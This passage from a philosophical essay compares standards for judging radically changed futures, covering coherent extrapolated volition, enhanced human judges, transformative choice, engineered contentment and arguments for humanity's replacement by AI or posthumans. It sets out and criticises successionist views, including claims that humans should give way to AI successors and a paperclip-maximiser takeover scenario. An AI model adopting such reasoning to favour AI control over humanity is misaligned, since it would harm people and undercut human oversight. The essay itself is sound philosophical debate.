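The result can be uncertain in several ways. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where the AI cannot predict what Fred would want, and "muddle" for cases where Fred's wishes contradict each other, as when he would reject a banana if he had one and complain if he did not. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. He would accept a short-distance conclusion as soon as he heard it, but would need long education and argument to accept a medium-distance one. He would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

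People's wishes cohere when many people strongly agree, their wishes have little spread or muddle, and nobody strongly disagrees. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a shorter version, in which the AI acts only to the extent that most existing humans, once extrapolated, would predictably want the same things. For example, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, but agree much less about what to do instead.

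The AI holds back where people's wishes do not cohere. If humanity's course depends on decisions that people have not made yet, the AI should leave the options open and wait. It also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves have an 80% chance of attaching huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot follow. This would be a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake. If the whole calculation turns out to be too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely".

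Yudkowsky changed his mind about parts of this proposal before he published it. He had begun to worry that rules requiring so much agreement would make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. He came to see the coherence rules as suggestions for a pleasant world, and the extrapolation as only a first step, which humanity's volition could rewrite or abolish.

Judging the future by what people would endorse after reflection gives a shared verdict only where people would largely agree. If nearly everyone, after reflection, would strongly oppose the end of parents' love for their own children, then a society without that love is bad in that respect. But if half of humanity would mourn the end of privacy and the other half would welcome it, the standard gives no common verdict. Whether reflection would lead people to agree is a separate question about the convergence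 of values.

Claiming to know what another person would want on reflection is also risky. Yudkowsky thinks people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and a politician who overrules them cannot claim to be following their volition. The same warning applies to anyone who defends an unpopular future by saying that its opponents would like it if they were wiser.

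### Comparing lives that do not fit in one mind

In the 1990s several philosophers, including Sobel and Connie Rosati, asked whether a fully informed judge is possible. To compare two lives, the judge has to know what it is like to live each one, but having some experiences rules out having others. Sobel's example is a first kiss. The judge would need an accurate impression of each of the many first kisses a person might have had. But a judge who has already experienced a few of them can't experience the next one as a first.

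Rosati's version of the problem concerns character. What a life is like depends partly on the temperament of the person living it. A cautious person and a reckless one, for example, would experience the same mountain climb differently. A judge who could fully grasp what each life is like for the person living it would need a personality unlike either of theirs, so it is unclear why the cautious person should accept that judge's preferences as a guide to her own good.

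The difficulty is worse for posthuman lives. The judge must have no interest in music to know what it is like to live happily without that interest, but she must love music to know what is lost. She could perhaps experience both lives in turn and remember them, but she would still either care about music or not when she compared them.

One reply is that an informed-desire theory need not require full acquaintance with every possible life or rank every pair of lives. People choose between careers, countries and partners without full acquaintance with any of them, and some of these choices are clearly better informed than others. Bostrom assumes only that some pairs of possible lives are comparable, and leaves open whether all are. A theory of this kind could rank a long healthy life above a short painful one without ranking a mathematician's life against a dancer's. Sobel, who had pressed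 the objection himself, still thought in 2009 that informed-desire accounts were the most plausible theories of wellbeing available. But such a theory may leave unsettled many of the comparisons that matter most for a radically different future.

### Why anyone should improve the judge

David Enoch raised a different objection in 2005, using the example of a watch. Repairing a watch makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch, and a better watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no point in repairing it. The same seems to hold for attitudes. If facts about value are independent of our attitudes, an informed and careful judge is more likely to find them. But people who think that attitudes create value have no such reason to improve the judge. According to Enoch, they appeal to idealised attitudes only because our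 actual desires give embarrassing answers.

Sobel answers that the improved judge can discover non-moral facts about what each option would be like. People who want to find out which flavour of ice cream they like best sensibly cleanse their palates between spoonfuls and vary the order. They need not believe that one flavour is objectively best, because they only want an accurate taste of each. A desire that rests on a false picture, such as the one for the high school sweetheart, is in a sense not a desire for the real option. Someone who thinks that value comes from desires therefore has good reason to favour desires that respond to things as they are.

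Enoch conceded that his argument does not apply to theorists who openly aim to revise the ordinary idea of value. Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that both sides overlook the very different roles idealisation can play in a theory that bases a person's good on her attitudes.

Sobel's answer is convincing for information and imagination, but it does not obviously extend to other improvements. Making the judge calmer, kinder or more impartial does not give her a more accurate picture of the options, so Firth's ideal observer and Yudkowsky's better version of Fred need further defence. Yudkowsky could reply that Fred himself wants to be less hateful, so the improvement comes from Fred's own values. Moral realists have an easier defence, because they can say that calm and impartial people tend to make fewer moral mistakes.

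### Too many ways to reflect

Even if some idealisation makes sense, there may be many ways to idealise and no fact about which is correct. Suppose a woman with unlimited time to reflect is torn between loyalty to her family and the conviction that everyone's interests count equally. If she first spends ten years caring for her sick father, impartial morality may come to seem cold to her. If she first spends ten years on famine relief, she may come to see family loyalty as self-indulgence. In either order, she will eventually have both experiences and know the same facts, but her final values could still depend on which experience came first.

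For a realist, one of these results may be closer to the truth. Someone who thinks the woman's reflection determines what is good for her cannot say this, because on that view there is no independent truth about her good for her reflection to get right.

Letting her choose the method herself doesn't solve the problem, because people can be wrong about how they should reflect, and if her present preference decides the matter, nothing can correct it. Asking what method she would choose after reflection assumes that we already know which kind of reflection to use. Similarly, a club can't settle a dispute about who its members are by a vote of the members, because it would first have to know who can vote. It also doesn't help much if people who have been through a method approve of it, since people who complete a cult's training usually approve of that training too.

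Yudkowsky saw a version of this problem. He hoped that a reasonable first definition of volition would lead to a better one, but acknowledged that different starting points might lead to different final definitions, each acceptable by its own standards.

A defender of this standard can accept some vagueness. Some men are clearly bald, even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. Similarly, if almost every reasonable way of reflecting leads people to reject a future of constant agony, they can reject that future without first finding the one correct way to reflect. People can also improve their judgement in small steps, assessing each one with the judgement they already have. Under nearly any account of reflection, learning that the diamond is in box B is an improvement. The standard is therefore most reliable for clear mistakes and for verdicts that many methods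 share, and much less reliable when it depends on how a person resolves a deep conflict between her own values.

### Enhanced humans as judges

The judges discussed so far have all been imaginary, but enhanced humans would be real, and some of them would know more, reason better and have had more experiences than anyone alive today. Whether their approval shows what the rest of us would endorse after reflection depends on what the enhancement has changed. The section on the third standard considers whether their approval counts in its own right.

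Suppose a woman opposes a plan to let people read each other's thoughts. She values privacy only because she believes that people exploit each other's secrets. An enhancement gives her perfect recall and lets her follow very long statistical arguments. She studies decades of records from towns that have tried the plan, finds that blackmail and persecution have almost disappeared, and drops her objection. She still wants people to be safe from one another. Given enough time, she could explain the evidence to her former self and expect her to agree. This is very close to what Lewis and Railton had in mind, and her new opinion should carry weight with people who share her old one. If she had valued privacy for its own sake, the records alone would have given her no reason to stop valuing it.

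Now suppose a father opposes replacing families with communal nurseries. An enhancement makes him more intelligent, but it also makes him care about his own daughter no more than about any other child. Afterwards he approves of the nurseries. He has learned nothing new about nurseries or children, and his former self could have read every argument he now gives without being persuaded. His approval reflects how he has changed, and it doesn't show what he would have concluded if he had become more intelligent and still loved his daughter as before.

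In principle, we can separate the two kinds of change by asking whether the new information alone would alter the verdict. But one treatment might change both information and motives, and nobody could then observe how the father would have judged with only one of those changes. Researchers might learn something by comparing people who had received different enhancements. If those with better reasoning and unchanged attachments still opposed the nurseries, the father's approval would appear to come from his new motives.

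Some changes in motivation do count as improvements. If the father had long wished to be less partial, his new outlook would be partly his own achievement, as Fred's would be if he overcame his hatred of Steve. Agar's warning about transformative change applies when the father approves of the change only afterwards, but has much less force when he already wanted it.

The distinction is hardest to draw for new kinds of experience. Someone may have to acquire the ability to enjoy posthuman music to learn what it is like, gaining the knowledge and the motive together, much as adolescents learn what romantic love is by falling in love. John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges helps here because it relies on people who are fully acquainted with both options. An enhanced listener who can still enjoy Mozart the way we do is a better judge of what the change is worth than one who now finds Mozart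 unbearable. By the same test, a posthuman who enjoys the smell of dog excrement has learned what it is like for posthumans, but this does not show that it would be good for anyone with an ordinary human sense of smell.

Bostrom lists conditions under which a person could plausibly become posthuman and remain the same person. She gains new capacities and keeps her old ones, which she can still use from time to time. The change is gradual and fits the story she tells about her life, and she freely and competently chooses each step. She also keeps her memories and many of her basic desires and relationships. He meant these as conditions for personal identity, but several of them also help to show whether she is a good judge for people like her former self. If she meets them, she can compare the two lives, and her judgement still draws on much of what she cared about before.

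Even she would fall well short of what the theories require, because she would not know everything and would not be disinterested in Firth's sense. Someone who has paid for an irreversible enhancement has a motive to think well of it, and the first volunteers will probably be people who already liked the idea. She may also be judging only her own enhanced life, whereas Railton's adviser considers what the ordinary self should want. She might be delighted with her life and still advise her former self against the change, perhaps because of what it did to her marriage.

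The contentment of the imagined society's members is weak evidence of what today's parents would want after reflection. It would be more useful to ask the members what they would advise parents who still love their own children. If they can neither remember nor imagine that love, they are not qualified to answer.

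## Judging by the approval of those who will live then

Under the third standard, the imagined society's world is good if its members are glad of it by their own values. They no longer have to stand in for today's parents.

The people who live in that future will know it firsthand. If a 90-year-old is the best judge of what another year at 90 is worth, as Bostrom argued, then someone who has lived in that society for two centuries should know better than we do whether its friendships are shallow or its days are dull. Its members, unlike us, will also have to live with its faults.

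The history of moral change seems to support this view too. Most people today approve of democracy and equality between the sexes and disapprove of violence and great differences in wealth. According to Morris's *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, most people thought the opposite for 10,000 years before the nineteenth century. Few of us wish those people could have blocked the change, and it is hard to see why we should have a veto that they should not have had.

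In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which the economist Robin Hanson makes a similar point. If people in 1960 had decided what all future computers could be like, they would probably have decided badly, because they could learn much of what they needed to know only by building computers. Hanson asks why our descendants shouldn't choose what they become, as we do. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett compares AIs whose values differ from ours with human children, who gain some control of the future even though they don't share their parents' exact values.

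These are good reasons to let later generations run their own affairs, but they do not show that later generations will always be right. A woman who leaves her house to her daughter should not forbid her daughter to sell the piano, but she can still think selling it would be a pity, and she may be right.

### Hanson's argument about descendants

Hanson directs the argument at people who fear AI because its values may differ from ours. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he assumes that human cultures are very malleable, that they have changed over the past 100,000 years at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. If he is right, our descendants will soon have values very unlike ours even if nobody builds an advanced AI. Some of us might live to see this and come into conflict with more powerful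 people who care about other things.

Hanson (2025) presses the point in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that training an AI tells us little about what it will want once it is powerful. Hanson objects that the same reasoning would condemn any descendants who change, since natural selection and culture also shape human descendants in ways that nobody can foresee. Some of his critics reply that AIs would change faster. Hanson doubts that clock time matters here, as opposed to how much the beings live through.

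He even counts AIs as our descendants. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he uses "genes" for whatever codes for our behaviour, including culture. People are now training AIs to express and value friendship, music, law and much else, and he expects AIs to pass these on to the AIs they help to build. He compares people who would prevent this with people who would ban leaving Earth for fear that settlers in space would one day outnumber those who stayed. He adds that natural selection favours instincts that favour one's descendants, however strange those descendants are. This last point is weak, because natural selection also favours jealousy, and that doesn't mean we should be more jealous.

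Critics have questioned Hanson's reading of history. In another conversation that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson lists things about our world that would upset people from the distant past, including our neglect of their gods, our disrespect for elders and our preference for romance over family duty. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies that many of those attitudes had a practical purpose. Someone who worshipped Apollo for the sake of the harvest might not mind stopping once he learned that worship didn't affect it. Mowshowitz thinks the average ancient Greek would recover from the shock and see a lot of good in our world.

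For the sake of argument, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts Hanson's account of history. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, he argues that if human values will drift until the future is worthless to us, even after reflection, people who care about the future have a reason to steer it. They would still want to leave room for moral progress, so he doesn't mean that they should fix today's values permanently. He also doesn't think that steering wrongs the people who would otherwise have existed. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who lives for paperclips, and someone diverts it to a button that will create Bill, who lives for moral rules, that person hasn't brainwashed Sally.

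Carlsmith also argues that our being glad the ancient Greeks did not make our values more Greek proves little, because almost any being is glad that the process that made it did not aim at different values. If we accidentally created beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they would be glad that we hadn't interfered. He thinks we should ask whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they left our values alone. One traditional answer is that they would, because Aristotle could have come to see that slavery was wrong. Hanson can't easily give that answer, because he thinks arguments have had little to do with how values change.

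This is a serious objection to the third standard, but it does not make the inhabitants' approval worthless. People can be glad of their values and still dislike their world, as music lovers with no instruments might. The standard therefore rules out futures in which people can't get what they care about, though it is much less effective at ruling out futures in which people have stopped caring about anything they can't get.

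Hanson himself does not always defer to those who come later. In *Staying Like Foragers*, he predicts that civilisations such as those built by descendants of today's Amish and Haredim will probably replace ours, and he looks for a way to save much of what we have. *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* observes that he sounds more worried about alien values in this case than about AI. The Amish of the future would presumably be content with their world, so his worry must rest on something other than whether they would approve of it.

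### Choosing for a self with other values

A person can face the same problem within a single life. L. A. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. His minions think you should obviously accept. But they are already vampires, and the change may be part of why they are enthusiastic.

Like the changes that worried Agar, the experiences that Paul calls transformative alter what a person cares about. They also teach her what something is like, which she could not have learned in any other way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience*. Falling in love for the first time can do both. On the usual theory of rational choice, she should estimate how good each option would be for her and choose the best. But before a transformative experience, she can't properly imagine one of the options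 and doesn't know what she will want afterwards.

Paul's solution, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience* describes it, is for the person to decide instead whether she wants to discover what the new life is like, whether or not it turns out to be pleasant. That may be a sensible way to decide whether to have a child. It is less helpful to someone who is considering an irreversible enhancement and mainly wants to know whether it will go well, since she would discover what her new life was like even if it were wretched.

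Richard Pettigrew concentrates on the change in values. He spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, and realised that his values at the time might favour staying childless while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. *Choosing for Changing Selves* proposes that a person facing such a choice should treat herself as a collective of past, present and future selves. The collective's choice depends on her present beliefs about what is likely to happen, but each outcome is scored by a weighted average of how her various selves would value it. In his project description for the University of Bristol, Pettigrew compares this averaging with combining climate scientists' judgements about future sea level. The comparison is imperfect, because the scientists are all estimating the same fact, while a person's selves may want different things.

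Consider a woman who scores possible lives out of 10. Staying as she is scores 8 by her present values and 8 by her later ones, which would be much the same. Enhancement scores 3 by her present values and 9 by the new values it would give her. Leaving her past selves aside, let *w* be the weight of her later self and 1 − *w* the weight of her present self. Staying scores 8 whatever the weights are. Enhancement scores

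3(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 3 + 6*w*,

which is more than 8 only if *w* is greater than 5/6. With equal weights, enhancement scores 6 and she should stay as she is.

Much therefore depends on the weights, which Pettigrew discusses at length. Giving her present self all the weight would be hard to defend. In a later essay, Carlsmith imagines someone so afraid of losing her exact values that she can't risk reading a book or falling in love, and would have to make herself dictator immediately. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) cite both Paul and Pettigrew in arguing against anchoring people to their current values, which a personal AI assistant might do.

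Counting every year of her life equally sounds fairer, but it makes the choice depend, oddly, on when she has the treatment and how long she lives afterward. If she has it at 40 and lives to 300, she will hold her new values for 260 of her 300 years. That gives them a weight of about 0.87, just enough to favor enhancement. If she has it at 60, their weight is 0.8 and she should refuse. A treatment that promised a longer life would be harder to turn down for that reason alone, even if she thought the extra years would be wasted.

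The calculation also assumes that a 9 from the enhanced woman can be compared with an 8 from the woman she is now. Enhancement might make her easier to please, so that her 9 corresponds to only 7 on her present scale. The formula then becomes 3 + 4*w*, which never reaches 8, so no weight would justify the treatment. Or she might become capable of joys beyond the top of her present scale, so that her 9 corresponds to 13 and any weight above one half would justify it. She can't settle which is right by trying both lives, because after the treatment she will be rating them on the new scale.

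The weights are harder to set for a whole civilisation than for one woman. Unlike her, a generation that remakes its descendants is choosing for other people. If everyone who will ever live counts equally, people alive now may together have almost none of the total weight, because so many more could come later.

More worryingly, the later self gains influence by being easy to satisfy. A second treatment might leave the woman's life just as bad by her present values, at 3, but make her perfectly delighted with it, at 10. It would win once her later self's weight exceeded 5/7, a lower threshold than the enhancement's.

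### Engineered contentment

People can become easy to satisfy without any treatment. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discusses the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive, because they adjust to what is available through a process the person neither controls nor notices. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from learning by experience that one prefers the country to the city. One sign of an adaptive preference is that the old desire returns once the person can satisfy it.

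A more troubling example comes from Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000), which describes badly nourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water. They had not protested before a government programme gave them information about their situation, because they knew no other way of living. Few people would say that their situation was acceptable before then. Nussbaum responds with a list of central capabilities, such as bodily health, that everybody should have the chance to exercise. This protects the women, but only by adding a measure that doesn't depend on their approval.

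The members of the imagined society need not be like the fox. If they still have instruments and teachers and could take up music tomorrow, they aren't uninterested because music has been denied to them. That might be the reason if their ancestors destroyed the instruments.

A designer could also produce contentment on purpose. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, technicians condition each caste from infancy to like the work it will do. A company might one day build AI systems that approve of any treatment, so their approval would not be evidence that they were treated well. A government could get a similar result by persecuting its critics until only admirers were left to survey.

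The experience machine, which most of the philosophers in Bourget and Chalmers's survey declined to enter, raises a different problem. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a user who seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend but is floating in a tank, without knowing it, with electrodes attached to her head. Nozick thought people would refuse to enter because we want to actually do certain things, be certain kinds of people, and have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

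The user would approve of her life in the machine because she thinks she is living the life of a novelist. Her approval depends on a mistake, as does the wish to marry the high school sweetheart. Somebody who knows all about the tank and still prefers it is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky has suggested that a future without contact with reality would lose almost all its value, but Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with one. Familiarity may also affect people's answers. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and around half chose to stay in it.

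### Coming to approve in the right way

A defender of the third standard might reply that approval counts only if people came to it in the right way, but it is hard to say what that way is. They should not be deceived about the world they live in, which excludes Nozick's ordinary user, and they should know something about the alternatives, as Nussbaum's villagers at first did not. But we can't also require that nobody else shaped their values. No one chooses her genes or upbringing, and hormones help explain why parents love their newborns, though nobody thinks this love counts for less as a result.

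Perhaps people's approval counts if they would still approve after learning what caused it. Parents who read about the hormones that help them bond with their children go on loving them, whereas a worker in Huxley's Brave New World might be furious to learn that he had been conditioned to like his work. But a thorough designer could also condition workers to be grateful for their conditioning, and they would then pass this test.

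Another test is whether people would object if their situation became worse. This rules out the AI systems that approve of everything, but not beings designed to want one particular bad thing. One of Douglas Adams's comic novels features an animal bred to want to be eaten. It might well object to neglect, or to diners who chose not to eat it, so its approval does depend on how people treat it.

The breeding seems wrong because the breeders wanted meat and fitted the animal's wishes to their own. Parents shape their children's wishes too, but usually at least partly for the children's sake. To tell the two cases apart, we need some idea of what is good for a child or an animal besides getting what it has learned to want. This is a problem for the third standard, which was supposed to leave such questions to the inhabitants. But the idea doesn't have to be very detailed. Hedonists and objective-list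 theorists could agree that nobody should breed a creature to enjoy an early death, because it would lose years that it could have enjoyed.

The imagined society might have become content without music because people lost interest in it over several centuries while the concert halls stayed open, or because a government drugged the water supply. Its members could be equally happy in both cases, but their approval counts for much more in the first.

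### Approval step by step

Slow change raises a separate problem, even when nobody deceives or drugs anybody. Suppose that each generation keeps 95% of its predecessor's priorities and approves of its successor. After *n* generations, the share of the first generation's priorities that remains is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below half at the fourteenth generation and to about 36% at the twentieth. Twenty generations of 25 years would take 500 years, but enhanced people who revised their values by as much every decade could change to the same extent in 200 years, within a single long life.

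The 36% figure assumes that each change affects old and new priorities in equal proportion. If every generation replaced the same 5%, as happens with clothing fashions, the twentieth would still share 95% of the first generation's priorities. If every loss came out of the original priorities, five percentage points at a time, none of them would remain after twenty steps. So even if we know that each generation is close to the last, we know very little about where the process will end.

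It is also unclear what counts as keeping a priority. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson imagines someone who can bear to lose a particular song as long as people still like hip hop, or to lose hip hop as long as people still like music. That person might even accept the end of music if people enjoyed something else that was complex and demanded great skill. Hanson sees no principled place to stop generalizing. A society that gave up music could therefore be described as abandoning a priority or as keeping what mattered about it, depending on what its members do instead.

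Even if each generation approves of the next, the first may not approve of a later one. Suppose each generation keeps 95% of the previous generation's priorities and approves of any society that shares at least 90% of its own. The first generation would approve of the second and of the third, which shares about 90.3% of its priorities. It would not approve of the fourth, which shares about 86%, although the third generation would. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid described a similar gap in memory, in which an old general remembers being a young officer but not being a boy, although as a young officer he remembered his boyhood.

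Carlsmith gives an example in which every step is lawful and welcome. A group of kind, cooperative people love making paperclips. They work hard, trade honestly and make everyone else richer, and over several decades they come to own most things. They harm nobody, and people with other interests keep ample resources, but most of the future's resources go into paperclips. Carlsmith regards this as a "catastrophic waste of potential". He also insists that this group is very different from one that kills everyone and takes their property, because it has wronged nobody.

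A chain of approvals can therefore show that nobody seized the future by force or fraud, which matters a great deal in deciding whether anyone has a right to complain. But the people at the start might still have found the outcome unacceptable, and they might have been right to object.

The first generation might accept the outcome in advance if they approve of the process. Many parents sincerely want their children to make up their own minds, even though they know their grandchildren may be strange to them. But few would accept every possible result. If the first generation wanted some protection, they could ask their successors to compare themselves from time to time with them as well as with their own parents, and to keep the means of reversing the changes.

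If the twentieth generation still has the instruments and understands why people once loved music, but doesn't go to concerts, the first generation has a fairly weak complaint. Its complaint is stronger if parents no longer love their own children and have lost the capacity to do so. Every generation might have approved of the next, yet by the end nobody would be able to tell what they had given up.

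## Judging by an impartial measure of value

The fourth standard is how much value a future contains, no matter who has it or when, so a future can be good by this standard even if nobody alive today would endorse it.

An impartial measure of value avoids some problems of the other three standards. Slaveholders can't make slavery good by approving of it, and animals count even though they can't argue their own case. But an impartial measure also doesn't guarantee human beings a place in the future. If other beings could make better use of the world, it seems to imply that they should have it.

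### The case for replacing humanity

The philosopher Derek Shiller accepts this conclusion in his paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He assumes that people will one day be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, so that they could fall in love, write novels and feel joy. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires.

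Shiller then argues from the widely accepted view that it would be wrong to make ourselves a little richer by heating the planet and leaving later generations with much worse lives. This would be wrong even though the people who suffer would not have existed if we had acted differently, because our policies also affect who is born. Since our choice doesn't make any of them worse off, the wrong seems to lie in choosing a future with less wellbeing over one with more. He infers that we also have reason to choose a future with much more wellbeing when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if different beings will live in it.

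Humans need a lot of food, land and energy. Once artificial beings can live much better lives on the same resources, Shiller thinks the decent thing for humanity to do is die out and leave the world to them. He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could have fewer children, and the last humans would have their artificial successors for company. He does not want to stop anyone from having children, and he leaves open whether it would be wrong to refuse. Another philosopher, Eric Dietrich, is blunter in *After The Humans Are Gone*, where he says the best thing that could happen to humans and the rest of life on Earth would be for us to develop intelligent machines and then bring about our own extinction.

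Some people think that human imperfections give life its depth. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever obstacles make for the best lives, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery by luck. The second point closely resembles the reasoning behind the reversal test. Others would rather improve humans than replace them. Shiller expects that building new minds will be easier than repairing existing bodies, and he adds that even perfected humans would still need food. To the objection that humans are valuable because they add to the world's diversity, he answers that designed beings could differ from each other far more than people do, and that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species.

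Shiller's argument is least convincing about what humans would lose. He considers whether the last generations would be comfortable, but many people also want humanity, or their own families, to continue. If that wish counts, the loss is large even if everyone dies peacefully at 90. Shiller treats such attachments as a bias like favouring one's own sex or race, a comparison that Williams rejected. Cohen's complaint about the museum also applies, since the proposal treats people as vessels for wellbeing that we should replace when better ones become available.

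*Why I am not a successionist* expresses a preference for our actual descendants spreading over the planets, even if they did so more slowly and the future contained fewer objective "utils", or units of value. This preference is not impartial, so it does not refute Shiller by his own standard. But it shows that someone can accept that the successors' world would contain more value and still refuse to make way for it.

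Shiller acknowledges that readers who can't accept his conclusion may take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. It is easiest to doubt that people could build conscious minds or know that they had. He finds this doubt reasonable but warns that it doesn't answer the moral question, which a better understanding of minds could raise again.

### What the successors are like

At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused him of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to future digital life forms. Musk agreed that he was pro-human, and the disagreement apparently ended their friendship. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander recalls the dispute and says he can imagine stories that would put him on either side.

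In his optimistic story, AIs resemble humans but are smarter. They live peacefully with people for a while, some humans and AIs merge, and eventually the AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy. They remember humans fondly, quarrel about politics, build monuments, and make art that we could no more understand than a caveman could understand *Ulysses*. In the pessimistic story, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It is not conscious, has no interest in art or philosophy, and destroys all records of human history to use their atoms.

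Page and Musk could therefore have agreed about what is valuable and still disagreed about AI, if they pictured different successors. Alexander expects something between the two stories. He would be more willing to accept successors that are conscious, exist as distinct individuals and care about art, science and philosophy, but he doesn't assume they will have any of these traits. Almost any AI would study physics, because physics is useful for almost any goal. But if people make art and music mainly to signal something to each other, an AI with a different relationship to individuality might have no reason to make any.

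Alexander also doubts that humans will secure a place in the future by merging with AI. For about ten years after the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone. The human no longer adds anything, and Alexander expects that the human part of a cyborg would add nothing either.

Even ideal successors would not fully satisfy Alexander. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take the Earth. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own, but he bets that even Page would want humanity to fight back. Alexander's reason is that everyone has basic rights to life, liberty and property. An impartial judge can accept this, because how good an outcome would be is a separate question from what anyone may do to bring it about. Shiller also rules out force.

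Some supporters of succession give little weight to what the successors would be like. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it, even though the machines may displace them from existence. But inevitability would not make succession good, just as it does not make ageing good.

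The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would gladly let it, instead of humanity, determine the future of life. In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, he puts the idea to Carlsmith, who thinks of the successor as a whole civilisation growing wiser, with AI as a set of tools that help people think more clearly. Faggella's definition leaves open what wisdom is. It also depends on your own willingness to hand over control, so you need a view about what is valuable before you can apply it.

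### When an unaligned AI would be good enough

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to define the condition more precisely in a 2018 post, which *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* analyses. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 100, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must be worth more than 90. An AI civilisation worth 50 would be far better than extinction but still well below that threshold.

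Christiano separates whether an AI is a moral patient, a being whose welfare matters in its own right, from whether we should want its goals fulfilled. People who feel compassion for a conscious AI may conclude that we should want both, but we can have a duty to treat an AI kindly without having a duty to give it the galaxy. He thinks an AI's goals matter more for the long-run future than its experiences, because its goals determine what it will do with all the other stars. Even if conscious beings happened to be useful for its projects, he would expect little value from them, since nobody would be trying to make their lives go well.

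He suspects that people who would be happy for AI "descendants" whatever they did are picturing children. He thinks corporations are an equally good comparison, and that it is far from obvious that an automated PepsiCo maximising profit across the universe would be worth anything. It might also be much better than humans at seeming human, so anyone who questioned it would look like a moral monster. By contrast, Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that people who see little value in unaligned AI are often picturing the paperclip maximiser, a stereotype that real systems may not fit.

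Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and he describes a deliberately far-fetched way to make one. Programmers simulate evolution on an Earth-like planet until it produces a civilisation almost as advanced as ours. They test whether its members would hand their own world to a simulated civilisation rather than risk extinction. If so, the programmers show them the real world and give them control. If every civilisation of this kind did the same, they would in effect trade places, which seems better for all of them than each running a 10% risk of extinction. We would have reason to favour such successors, even if they did not share our particular goals, because they came about much as we did and would treat others as we had treated them.

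Christiano's rough guess was that the flourishing of unaligned AIs on their own terms would recover about 25% of the expected value lost by failing to align them. He added that further thought could move the figure down to 0% or above 90%. Given that uncertainty, he would still much rather build aligned AI. People who keep control can think for longer and still hand the world over later, but they can't take it back if their successor's flourishing turns out to have little value.

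### Posthumans as successors

A similar argument applies to enhanced humans. The philosopher Julian Savulescu holds that prospective parents should choose, among the children they could have, the one with the best prospects of a good life. Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, extends this to humanity as a whole. Most people want humanity to have descendants. If posthumans would have better lives than humans, humanity should aim for posthuman descendants. Rueda's Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity is a duty to direct enhancement towards a posthuman existence substantially more valuable than what came before.

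If radical enhancement eventually created the barriers to reproduction that Agar thinks possible, following the principle could end the human species without killing anyone, and a strict utilitarian might regard this as a duty. If the average posthuman had a wellbeing of 10 and the average human had 5, six billion posthumans would have a total of 60 billion units, while ten billion humans would have 50 billion.

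Rueda sets out this reasoning in order to reject it. Many people would refuse to take part, so humans and posthumans would probably live side by side, which could lead to new hierarchies or violence. Earlier generations, and the animals used in research, would bear the burdens of pursuing a benefit that might never arrive, since an asteroid could strike halfway through the transition. We also don't know what posthumans would value. They might care more about being free to choose their own way of life than about the wellbeing we had planned for them. Or they might become dissatisfied with their lives and seek their own extinction so that a post-posthuman species could replace them.

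The worries about conflict and wasted sacrifice would be much weaker if the transition became safe and required little sacrifice, because an impartial calculation already includes these harms. Rueda's doubt about what posthumans would value is harder to resolve, since nobody can begin the calculation without deciding what makes a life go well.

### Bliss or striving

The main theories of wellbeing have mostly the same practical implications today. People enjoy and want good health, close friends and interesting work, and these things either appear on most objective lists or help people get things that do.

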